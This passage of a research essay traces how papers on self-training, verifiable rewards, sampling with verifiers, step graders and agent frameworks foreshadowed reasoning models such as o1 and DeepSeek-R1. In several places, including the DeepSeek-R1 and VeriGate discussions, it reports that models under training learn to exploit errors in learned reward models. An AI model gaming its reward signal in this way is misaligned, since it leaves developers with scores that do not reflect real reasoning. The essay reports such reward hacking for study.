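In tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Shao and colleagues found that training on fresh attempts from the current model worked better than training on attempts from the starting model, and that GRPO beat simply reinforcing the right answers. GRPO raised the scores of their main 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH. GPT-4 scored 52.9 percent on MATH in the same comparison.

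This was a striking result for a model of that size, but reinforcement learning added only the last 4.9 points. The base model had already reached 36.2 percent after training on mathematical web pages, and fine-tuning on worked solutions had added about ten points. Shao and colleagues took the rewards from a learned reward model, trained on judgments of correctness, rather than directly from an answer key.

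Shao and colleagues also reported evidence against a coming jump. When the model made many attempts at each problem, reinforcement learning increased how often its most common answer was right, but not how often at least one attempt was right. Training seemed to make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, without enabling it to solve new ones. Singh and colleagues had seen gains on both measures, so the published evidence conflicted. Shao and colleagues suspected that familiar questions and simple sampling had held their method back. Even so, a reader in February 2024 had good reason to suspect a limit to what this kind of training could achieve.

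### Quiet-STaR and longer thoughts

STaR needs questions with answers, which make up a tiny part of all text. In March 2024 Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, removed that requirement by having a model practise on ordinary web pages. After every token, a word or piece of a word, the model writes several short hidden thoughts and then predicts the text that follows. The reward for a thought is

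log p(following text, given this thought) − log(average p over the thoughts at that point)

so a thought earns a positive reward if it helps prediction more than its rivals do. The web page itself serves as the answer key.

Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in this way and then tested it on questions it had not been trained for. Its score rose from 5.9 to 10.9 percent on GSM8K and from 36.3 to 47.2 percent on CommonsenseQA. These scores are low because the model had to answer at once, without writing out its reasoning. In figures collected by Shao and colleagues, the same base model scored 40.3 percent on GSM8K when it saw worked examples and could write a chain of thought. Hidden thoughts were therefore a poor substitute for written reasoning, but they could improve it. On a sample of 128 problems, the majority answer from eight written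 solutions was right 47.7 percent of the time with Quiet-STaR and 40.6 percent without.

Scores rose with the length of the thoughts, which was the most informative result for a forecaster. A reader in March 2024 could have inferred that models can learn to use extra test-time compute, and that more of it helps. But the thoughts were very short, only 16 tokens in one reported run, and generating one after every token took a lot of compute. In several runs, scores eventually fell as training went on. Zelikman and colleagues wrote that a better model would probably gain disproportionately, but again they had not tested one. A follow-up, *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), addressed the extra compute by using a final stage of reinforcement learning to return the model to ordinary prediction without the thoughts.

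### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI released o1-preview six months later. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and would place among the top 500 US students on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifier for the national olympiad. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it was more accurate than people with PhDs.

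The announcement described the training only in general terms. It said that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. The system card, a safety document that OpenAI (2024) published the same day, describes the training in the same way.

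OpenAI left out nearly everything that another laboratory would need to repeat the work. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a newsletter report on the release, notes that OpenAI had not disclosed the models' size, architecture or training details. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) explains that users could not see the chain of thought either, only the final answer and a count of the hidden tokens.

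Outsiders could only guess how o1 worked. *Evaluation of OpenAI o1* (2024), published the month o1 was released, suggested that the model might generate several lines of reasoning in parallel and select the most promising, and compared this to Quiet-STaR. Three months later, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a proposed roadmap for reproducing o1, still treated search as the way to implement its thinking, citing the game-playing program AlphaGo. An online explainer, *o1 a technical primer*, held that o1 uses no explicit search and had learned through reinforcement learning to search within a single chain of thought. The earlier papers had settled so little that informed people still disagreed widely after the release.

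In the April 2025 system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI (2025) still described the training in a single general sentence about large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. The public therefore does not know which problems OpenAI used, how it computed the reward, or how much training it did. Checks on final answers probably played a large part, since the biggest gains came where such checks are easy, but OpenAI's statements do not establish this.

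### Verifiable rewards in the open

Two open projects then showed how much the scale of training matters. In the first, *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (November 2024) gave the approach its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They replaced the learned reward model with a function that checks the answer and returns 10 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Their roughly 30,000 training questions came from GSM8K, MATH and a set of instructions that a program can check, such as limits on the form of an answer. They described the method as a simplified form of STaR and its successors, and found that the check worked better alone than with a reward model's score added.

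The gains Tülu 3 reported in November were small. On a model with 8 billion parameters, GSM8K rose from 84.3 to 87.6 percent and MATH from 42.0 to 43.7 percent. On the 70-billion version, MATH rose from 62.3 to 63.0 percent, GSM8K stayed at 93.5, and the average over all tests went from 75.9 to 76.0. A later revision added a model with 405 billion parameters, which gained 7.4 points on MATH. Tülu 3 appeared two months after o1-preview and so cannot have signaled it, but the comparison is useful because a reader who knew only the November figures would have seen a finishing step that took little compute, and no sign of a model like o1.

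DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. DeepSeek trained the paper's first model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO alone to a large pretrained model, with no worked solutions to imitate. The model earned reward for a correct final answer or a program that passed its tests, and also for placing its reasoning and answer between the right markers. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models, whether they judged steps or outcomes, because the model being trained can learn to exploit their mistakes during long training.

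R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, according to the paper's revised version. Taking the majority answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7 percent. The chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands without any instruction to write more. The model began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and both the length of the model's attempts and its score jumped.

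| | Tülu 3 (70B) | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 671 billion, of which 37 billion act on each token |
| Attempts during training | Up to 400,000 | About 5.3 million |
| Maximum length of an attempt | 2,048 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| Change in mathematics score | MATH, 62.3 to 63.0% | AIME 2024, 15.6 to 77.9% |

The scores come from different tests, and the runs differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. But both projects rewarded correct answers, so doing that cannot by itself explain a jump of 62 points. Lambert and colleagues noticed that their 70-billion-parameter model had changed very little during training, which suggests that they had tested the method only lightly.

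R1-Zero started from a pretrained model whose training data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek concluded that the pretrained model already had much of the potential for reasoning, and that drawing it out took hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation. This fits STaR's failure on GPT-2, since a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from rewards.

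DeepSeek trained R1 in more stages than R1-Zero, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples. The fine-tuned model scored 59.0 percent on the AIME, far above the base model but well below R1-Zero, and reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0 percent. Next, DeepSeek sampled many solutions, kept the good ones and fine-tuned on them, much as STaR had done. After a last stage of reinforcement learning, R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME. Its gains in software engineering were small, and DeepSeek explained that tests in that field run too slowly for reinforcement learning on the same scale.

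### How good the signal was

Published research gave a very good early signal of the principle. By March 2022, Zelikman and colleagues had shown in their STaR paper that a language model could learn from its own chains of thought with rewards for right answers, and had described the link to reinforcement learning. The signal could be dated earlier, since they credit expert iteration, a 2017 method in which a learner repeatedly imitates a slower, stronger version of its own play. But that earlier work did not involve language models writing out their reasoning, so STaR is a fairer starting point.

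The connection to the break itself is less certain. The best-documented link is between DeepSeekMath and R1, which share an algorithm and several authors, but R1 appeared four months after o1-preview. Calling STaR a signal for o1 means assuming that OpenAI's method resembled DeepSeek's, which is reasonable but not established.

The papers were a poor guide to the size of the coming gains. Before September 2024, the reported gains on mathematics tests were mostly around five or six points, on models well short of the frontier. A forecaster who added six points to the best model's score would have predicted an ordinary year's progress. More importantly, the evidence leaned against the gains continuing as training grew. ReST-EM's gains faded after a round or two, GRPO seemed only to make a model more consistent, and Quiet-STaR's scores eventually slipped. Zelikman and colleagues expected more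 from stronger models but had not demonstrated it.

A much stronger signal would have been a large model whose score was still climbing after a long run of reinforcement learning. None of these papers reported such a result before September 2024. OpenAI reported one only in its announcement of o1, too late to serve as a warning.

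## Sampling many solutions and grading them

The self-training papers are mostly relevant to the reinforcement learning behind o1. Early evidence about o1's other ingredient, more time to think, came from researchers who used more test-time compute on each question, usually by having a model write many solutions and then picking one.

### What a verifier is worth

A language model chooses each token partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Repeated sampling runs the model many times on the same problem. Researchers measure the benefit with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

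1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model is right 10 percent of the time, 20 attempts have an 88 percent chance of including a correct solution. A perfect verifier, such as a program that checks formal proofs, will find any correct solution among them, so the system scores 88 percent.

If the verifier is instead wrong one time in ten, it accepts 90 percent of right solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones. The system submits one of the accepted solutions at random. On average, the 20 attempts include 2 right solutions and 18 wrong ones, and the verifier accepts 1.8 of each. An accepted solution is therefore about as likely to be wrong as right, and the score is only 49 percent. Extra attempts hardly help, because they add accepted wrong solutions as fast as accepted right ones.

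| Chance of success per attempt | Verifier | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Perfect | 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | Wrong one time in ten | 10% | 49% | 50% |
| 1% | Perfect | 1% | 18% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | Wrong one time in ten | 1% | 7% | 8% |

The same verifier is worth much less on hard problems, where right solutions are rare and most of what it accepts is wrong.

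Majority voting submits the most common final answer and needs no verifier. It fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Best-of-n selection uses a learned verifier to score n solutions and submits the highest-scoring one. A weighted vote combines the two methods by adding up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and submitting the answer with the highest total.

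Ordinary benchmark scores, which count one attempt per problem, don't show how much sampling more solutions could add. A model that scores 10 percent might have a one in ten chance of solving each problem, and 20 attempts per problem with a perfect verifier would then raise its score to 88 percent. Or it might always solve a tenth of the problems and never solve the rest, so more attempts would add nothing.

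### Checking as a substitute for size

GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that STaR used, comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (October 2021), by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on worked solutions. Accuracy rose so slowly with size that, by a simple extrapolation, a model would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, to solve 80 percent of the problems.

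They then added a verifier, in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model, the generator, briefly on the worked solutions.
2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. Train a second model to predict those labels.

At test time, the generator produced 100 solutions to each problem, and the system submitted the one the verifier scored highest. The verifier was trained only on whether final answers were right, which makes it an outcome reward model. With the verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, a gain about equal to that from a 30-fold increase in model size.

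Accuracy rose with the number of solutions up to 400 and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The more solutions a system ranks, the more likely it is that one of these ranks first. In the example above, an imperfect verifier caused a plateau rather than a fall, because the system chose at random among the accepted solutions instead of always taking the one with the highest score.

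The extrapolation to 10^16 parameters failed within about a year. In November 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind reported 87.3 percent on GSM8K with a model of only 70 billion parameters in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). This is a good example of a trend fit that published research could have corrected, although the trend was in model size, not time. Verifiers account for only part of the result, because the same model had already reached 77.7 percent with fine-tuning and majority voting.

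DeepMind had taken sampling much further in February 2022 with AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program-writing systems, reports that AlphaCode generated millions of candidate programs for each problem. AlphaCode then filtered and clustered them down to a small set, a step that *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes as essential to its performance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022) notes that in simulated entries to ten contests, its average rank was in the top 54.3 percent of more than 5,000 human contestants. That was roughly the level of the median competitor. A reader could have concluded that sampling worked on harder problems than school arithmetic, but few users would pay for a million attempts at every question.

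A forecaster also needs to know how much test-time compute can replace a given amount of training compute. The clearest early estimate came from Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 small neural networks to play Hex using AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself and searches ahead before each move. A larger search uses more test-time compute. On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a 15-fold increase in test-time compute without changing the standard of play.

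Conversely, a program that searches 15 times as much plays as well as one with ten times the training. Training compute for frontier models has grown four- to sixfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 15 to 20 months. If the same ratio held for language models, a company that learned to use 15 times as much test-time compute would jump well over a year ahead of the trend. The estimate was public more than three years before o1. But a Hex program has the rules built in and can check who has won, and in 2021 there was little reason to assume that search would work as well on questions written in ordinary language.

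### Grading each step

A solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and a long solution can go wrong at a single step. A process reward model is a learned verifier that scores each step. For a solution with K steps, let yᵢ be 1 if step i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let rᵢ be the model's estimate that it is right. Training maximizes

Σ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)], summed over the K steps.

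An outcome reward model uses the same formula with one label for the whole solution.

To rank finished solutions, developers can combine the step scores into one number, for example by multiplying them or taking the lowest. Multiplying penalizes longer solutions, since ten steps that each score 0.95 give a total of 0.60. The scores can also guide a search while the model is still writing. Beam search, for instance, samples several possible next steps, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and repeats the process from each. Developers can also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

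Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome rewards for language models. Human annotators read 1,560 model-written solutions to GSM8K problems and marked the first major mistake in each. A 70-billion-parameter model then wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and a weighted vote chose the answer. Accuracy was nearly the same whether the vote was weighted with the process reward model (85.9 percent) or the outcome reward model (85.2 percent).

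The reasoning differed more, at least without a reward model. A model trained only on its own right answers, as in STaR, made a faulty step in 19.8 percent of the problems it answered correctly. For a model trained to imitate human solutions, the figure was 11.4 percent, and adding a reward model of either kind lowered that to about 4 percent. The outcome reward model was trained only on final-answer labels, but its scores matched human judgments of the steps better than they matched those labels.

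OpenAI repeated the comparison on a larger scale in May 2023, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). The researchers started from the base version of GPT-4 and collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, the harder set of competition problems. To make the labels more informative, they mostly showed annotators wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly. With 1,860 solutions per problem to choose from, the process reward model selected a correct one for 78.2 percent of problems, compared with 72.4 percent for the outcome reward model and 69.6 percent for majority voting. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions.

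The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled test on small models, using the large process reward model in place of human annotators. Process rewards outperformed outcome rewards at every training set size. They also did better on recent science and mathematics exams, scoring 72.9 percent against 63.8 percent for outcome rewards. Lightman and colleagues thought the earlier tie at DeepMind came from the small number of step labels. The easier test may also have contributed, since GSM8K solutions have few steps where errors can occur.

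Human step labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues, December 2023) replaced the annotators with more sampling. To label a step, a model completes the solution from that point eight times. If any completion reaches the known answer, the step counts as good. The label measures whether a step can still lead to the right answer, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct, but producing it takes only computation.

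| Model | Test | Solutions per problem | Majority vote | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 70B | GSM8K | 96 | 77.7% | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| LLaMA 2, 70B | GSM8K | 256 | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| Based on GPT-4 | MATH, 500 problems | 1,860 | 69.6% | 72.4% | 78.2% |
| LLaMA 2, 70B | MATH, 500 problems | 256 | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek, 67B | MATH, 500 problems | 256 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |

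The LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek rows come from Wang and colleagues, who also used the step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Mistral 7B rose from 28.6 percent on MATH to 33.0 percent with process rewards and 31.3 percent with outcome rewards. On GSM8K it rose from 77.9 percent to 84.1 percent with process rewards and 81.8 percent with outcome rewards. Process rewards led to higher scores on both benchmarks, but by only about two points.

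By the middle of 2024, process rewards looked like the natural next step. They had beaten outcome rewards in every comparison on MATH, and training them took little compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a survey of such methods, estimated that fine-tuning OpenAI's verifier took about 0.001 percent as much compute as pretraining. Automatic labeling was also growing quickly. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes 1.5 million automatic step labels, almost twice as many as OpenAI had collected from people.

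### Two papers in the summer before o1

*Large Language Monkeys*, published in July 2024, measured how far repeated sampling could go. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tried up to 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics, formal proofs and contest programming, and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported in software projects. To estimate pass@k, they drew N attempts at a problem, counted the c right ones, and computed

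1 − binom(N − c, k) / binom(N, k)

where binom(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the N would all be wrong.

Pass@k rose smoothly with the number of attempts, k, often closely following the curve exp(ak^b), where a and b are fitted constants. On SWE-bench Lite, an open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9 percent of issues with one attempt and 56 percent with 250, while the best system making a single attempt solved 43 percent. This comparison favors sampling, because it counts an issue as solved if any of the 250 attempts passes the benchmark's own tests, and a programmer with a new bug may have no such tests. Sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of the issues for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0 percent for $39.

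But sampling cannot make up for missing knowledge. The older Pythia models, which were probably trained on less code, solved no contest problems in 10,000 attempts.

On MATH, where no program can check a solution without knowing the answer, Brown and colleagues found a large gap between producing right answers and recognizing them. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, pass@k rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.4 percent with 10,000, while the best score from majority voting or a reward model rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. Lucky guesses may account for some of the 98.4 percent but probably not most, since Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions with correct answers and found valid reasoning in over 90 percent.

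This changes how a forecaster should read DeepSeek's earlier finding that reinforcement learning made a model more consistent without raising its pass@k. If a small model can already produce right answers to nearly all the problems but scores only about 41 percent after voting, then making it consistently right would add more than 50 points. Developers also know the answers to their training problems, so they have an almost perfect verifier during training. A reader who combined the two papers in July 2024 would have had good reason to expect large gains from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Brown and colleagues instead concluded that researchers needed better verifiers at test time.

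In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (August 2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues asked how best to use a fixed amount of test-time compute. They tested a PaLM 2 model on 500 MATH problems, sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. The model could either search with a process reward model or, after special training, repeatedly revise its own answer.

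The best method depended on the problem's difficulty. Easy problems gained most from revision, and harder ones from a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty matched ordinary best-of-n selection with as little as a quarter of the computation, not counting the considerable computation needed to estimate difficulty. No method helped much on the hardest fifth of the problems.

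Snell and colleagues also compared the model with one about 14 times larger that answered only once. For a fair comparison, both models had to use the same total computation over their lifetimes. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can multiply its test-time compute by

M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens a model generates in use divided by the number it saw in pretraining. With M = 14 and R = 0.16, the smaller model gets about 258 times its normal test-time compute. With R = 22, it gets only about 16 times. The smaller model did better on easy and medium problems when R was low. The larger one generally did better on the hardest problems and when R was high.

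The paper by Snell and colleagues came closest of all the sampling papers to predicting o1. Published about a month before o1-preview, it expected developers to shift computation from pretraining to answering, and proposed training models on the results of their own longer thinking. The model in its revision experiment resembled a reasoning model, in that it worked through a sequence of attempts and kept improving beyond the number of revisions it had practised. However, when it revised its answers without further checks, it turned about 38 percent of the right ones into wrong ones.

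However, extra test-time compute helped least on the hardest problems, which the best existing models failed. A frontier score can rise only if models solve such problems, so a careful forecaster might well have expected cheaper answers of the same quality and no jump in the frontier score.

### More thinking, without a step grader

Many researchers took o1 as confirmation that process rewards and search were the way forward. *Towards Large Reasoning Models*, a January 2025 survey by Hao, Xu and colleagues, described a "reinforced cycle" in which search produces reasoning for a process reward model to learn from, which then guides both training and further search. The survey presented o1 as a milestone on this path.

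In the same month, *DeepSeek-R1* described a model with scores comparable to o1's that used neither. DeepSeek had tried both early in the project and given up on them. It avoided all learned reward models for reasoning tasks because of the risk of exploitation, and it also found process rewards impractical. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it is hard in general reasoning to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step is right. Developers also have to keep retraining the reward model, which complicates the whole process.

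DeepSeek had also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the game-playing program AlphaGo. It treats possible continuations as branches of a tree and explores the promising ones further. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons why this failed. A text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, and the search depends on a "value model" that estimates how promising each branch is, which proved hard to train. DeepSeek accepted that tree search can improve answers at test time if a good value model already exists, but it could not use the search to keep improving the model.

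There were warnings before R1. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they sampled more than 400 solutions. Snell and colleagues found that OpenAI's published step labels were of little use for PaLM 2, because even best-of-n selection easily exploited a reward model trained on them. With their own labels, a strong search sometimes produced repetitive steps that added nothing, or solutions only a step or two long. Their most elaborate search generally did worst with the same amount of computation. These problems all came from choosing among a fixed model's answers. Reinforcement learning puts far more pressure on a verifier, because it changes the model itself in whatever direction raises the score.

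Later work mostly agrees with DeepSeek's concerns. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on process rewards can learn to exploit errors in those rewards without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says process reward models are weak because they predict whether a step is right, whereas a program can check it.

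Step graders continued to work for choosing among solutions. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, with the right search method and process reward model, a model with 1 billion parameters outperformed one with 405 billion on MATH problems, and one with 7 billion beat both o1 and R1 on mathematics tests. The best search method varied with the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem, so such gains are hard to carry over to a general product. Tree search has also returned to training, where *DeepSearch* (2025) combines it with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

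The sampling papers were therefore right that more test-time compute would improve results, but partly wrong about how. Their approach was to have a separate verifier guide or sort the model's attempts while it answered. R1 instead uses the verifier during training, where it can check answers exactly, and the trained model then uses its test-time compute on one long chain of thought in which it checks its own work. A forecaster who predicted gains from test-time compute in general would have done well, but a more specific prediction about process reward models would have missed the best-documented route to the break, though OpenAI may have taken a different one.

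### Proof verifiers and FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026. A possible early signal came in November 2025, when DeepSeek published a model trained to write proofs using a learned verifier. Less than a year earlier, DeepSeek had avoided learned verifiers in R1's reasoning training.

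Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began from the limits of rewarding final answers. That method had taken models from poor results to nearly full marks on some competitions within a year, but it cannot grade a proof, which may have no final answer to check. They therefore trained a verifier that reads a whole proof, writes an analysis of its faults, and gives it a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. If their score was s, the verifier earned the reward

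1 − |s′ − s|

The verifier could still give a flawed proof the right low score while inventing the flaws. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. By the second model's own ratings, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train the proof writer. About three-quarters of the proof writer's reward depended on the proof's quality, and the rest on how honestly it assessed its own work, so acknowledging a mistake earned more reward than falsely claiming success. As the proofs improved, they became harder to grade, so the team retrained the verifier on them. In the last two rounds, repeated automatic checks replaced the human graders entirely.

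This design addresses most of the objections in *DeepSeek-R1*. Nobody has to define a step, because the verifier grades the whole proof. Retraining is still necessary, but DeepSeek automated much of it. The earlier failure therefore seems to reflect the limits of the step graders of the time more than those of learned verifiers in general.

At test time, the system sampled on a scale close to that of the 2024 papers. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. It then repeatedly rewrote the best proofs to address their reported faults, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90.

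A reader in November 2025 could have inferred that training on checked results no longer needed problems with short answers. FrontierMath scores rose 54 points over the next nine months or so, but so far only the timing connects that rise to the change in training. FrontierMath problems have known answers, so the older kind of reward already suits them. Shao and colleagues list only tests of proofs for their model, and FrontierMath is not among them. Better checking of proofs could still help, since a model is more likely to solve a hard problem if it can find the errors in its own reasoning. Testing that would require FrontierMath scores for two versions of the same model, one trained with a proof verifier and one without.

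It is also unclear whether FrontierMath's trend broke at all. Todd gives scores for only two dates, which is too few to fit an earlier trend, and offers no technical cause for the rise between them. He says the forecasts that were too low, including his own of 32 percent, missed mainly because the faster pace that began in 2024 continued. That agrees with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which showed no new acceleration by September 2026.

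The percentage scale may also make the rise look more sudden than it was, because steady progress raises scores fastest in the middle of a benchmark's range. Under the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, the gain in capability that takes a model from 40 to 94 percent would take a weaker model from 1 percent to only 19 percent.

Proof verifiers may turn out to be a better signal of progress on open problems, which no benchmark measures. Shao and colleagues wanted models that could check their own work on these problems, where nobody knows the answer in advance. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. The timing fits again, and open problems match the paper's aim more closely than FrontierMath does. But linking these solutions to DeepSeek's method would require evidence of how the successful models learned to check their proofs. Until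 there is some, *DeepSeekMath-V2* is only a possible signal.

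## Agent frameworks and the rise in software benchmarks

More time to think is of limited use to a model that cannot look up a missing fact or run the program it is repairing. An agent framework, also called a scaffold or harness, is software that lets a model use tools, see the results and act again. Researchers began describing such frameworks in 2022, and over the next three years scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming tasks, rose from about 2 percent to about 80 percent. But the models improved along with the frameworks, and the benchmark itself changed.

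### Thought, action, observation

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., October 2022) set out the basic agent loop. At step t the model receives the history so far, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a an action, and it chooses the next action. Ordinarily the action comes from a fixed set A, such as searching Wikipedia or opening a page. ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is everything the model could write in ordinary language. An action from L, called a thought, changes nothing outside the model, but it joins the history and can guide later steps.

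A short example comes from SWE-agent, a later framework for repairing software:

1. **Observation.** The model has opened a Python file of 3,093 lines, and the framework shows it lines 401 to 409.
2. **Thought.** The model writes that the code should check whether all the powers in an equation are the same.
3. **Action.** It issues a command that replaces lines 404 to 407 with a version containing the check.
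4. **Observation.** The framework makes the change and shows the new text. The model can now run the program to see whether the bug is gone, and the loop continues.

Before ReAct, *WebGPT* (2021) trained a language model with human feedback to answer questions by navigating web pages. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) later trained a model to decide when to call a tool such as a calculator or search engine.

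Yao and colleagues tested ReAct mainly by giving PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, a few worked examples in the prompt. In a text game about household chores, ReAct's best run completed 71 percent of tasks, compared with 45 percent for the best run without thoughts. In a simulated online shop, it succeeded 40 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent without thoughts and about 60 percent for human experts. But it scored slightly below plain chain of thought on questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. Looking up facts prevented the model from inventing them, but it sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

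The household result may also have been flawed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that the gains came from worked examples that closely resembled the test tasks, not from mixing thoughts with actions.

For a forecaster, the most useful result in *ReAct* is that fine-tuning helped smaller models use the method. When Yao and colleagues only prompted the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of the four methods they compared. After they fine-tuned these models on 3,000 of ReAct's own successful attempts, an approach they borrowed from STaR, ReAct became the best. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat the 62-billion-parameter model with every prompting method. *ReAct* also suggested adding reinforcement learning, so the idea of training models to work inside the loop was public in 2022.

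### AutoGPT came too early

Many people first learned about agent frameworks through AutoGPT, an open-source program that the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023. A user typed in a goal, and the program repeatedly prompted GPT-4 to plan, search the web, save notes and choose the next step. Within weeks it was among the most popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users soon found that it repeated the same steps, lost track of what it had done and ran up bills without finishing the task.

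Small error rates greatly reduce the chance of success in a long loop. If any wrong step ruins a task, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish a 50-step task 8 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will finish 61 percent of the time. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, but early ones were bad at it. The standard version of GPT-4 could also process only about 8,000 tokens at once, which a few web pages would fill.

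AutoGPT's enthusiasts were right about the direction of progress, but anyone who took its popularity as a sign that agents would soon do long tasks reliably was too early, because the models could not yet use the agent loop well. AutoGPT had no benchmark result that might have revealed this.

### SWE-bench and the first gains

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, October 2023) supplied a suitable test, with 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each task gives the model a bug report or feature request and the project's code from before programmers addressed the issue. The model has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch succeeds if it passes the tests that accompanied the human fix and breaks none of the older ones.

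The first models tested wrote each patch in one go, rather than working in a loop, using files that a search program had picked as seemingly relevant. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the tasks. The projects averaged 438,000 lines of code, and in almost half of the tasks the search found none of the files that needed changing, even when it could return about 27,000 tokens of text.

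*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) let the model search and edit the code over several steps. With GPT-4 Turbo, it solved 12.47 percent of the full SWE-bench benchmark in spring 2024, while the best earlier system had solved 3.8 percent. Claude 3 Opus solved 10.46 percent with SWE-agent, up from 3.79 percent without it. That was slightly more than the 9.39 percent it had solved in a single attempt when Jimenez and colleagues showed it only the lines that needed changing and a little surrounding code.

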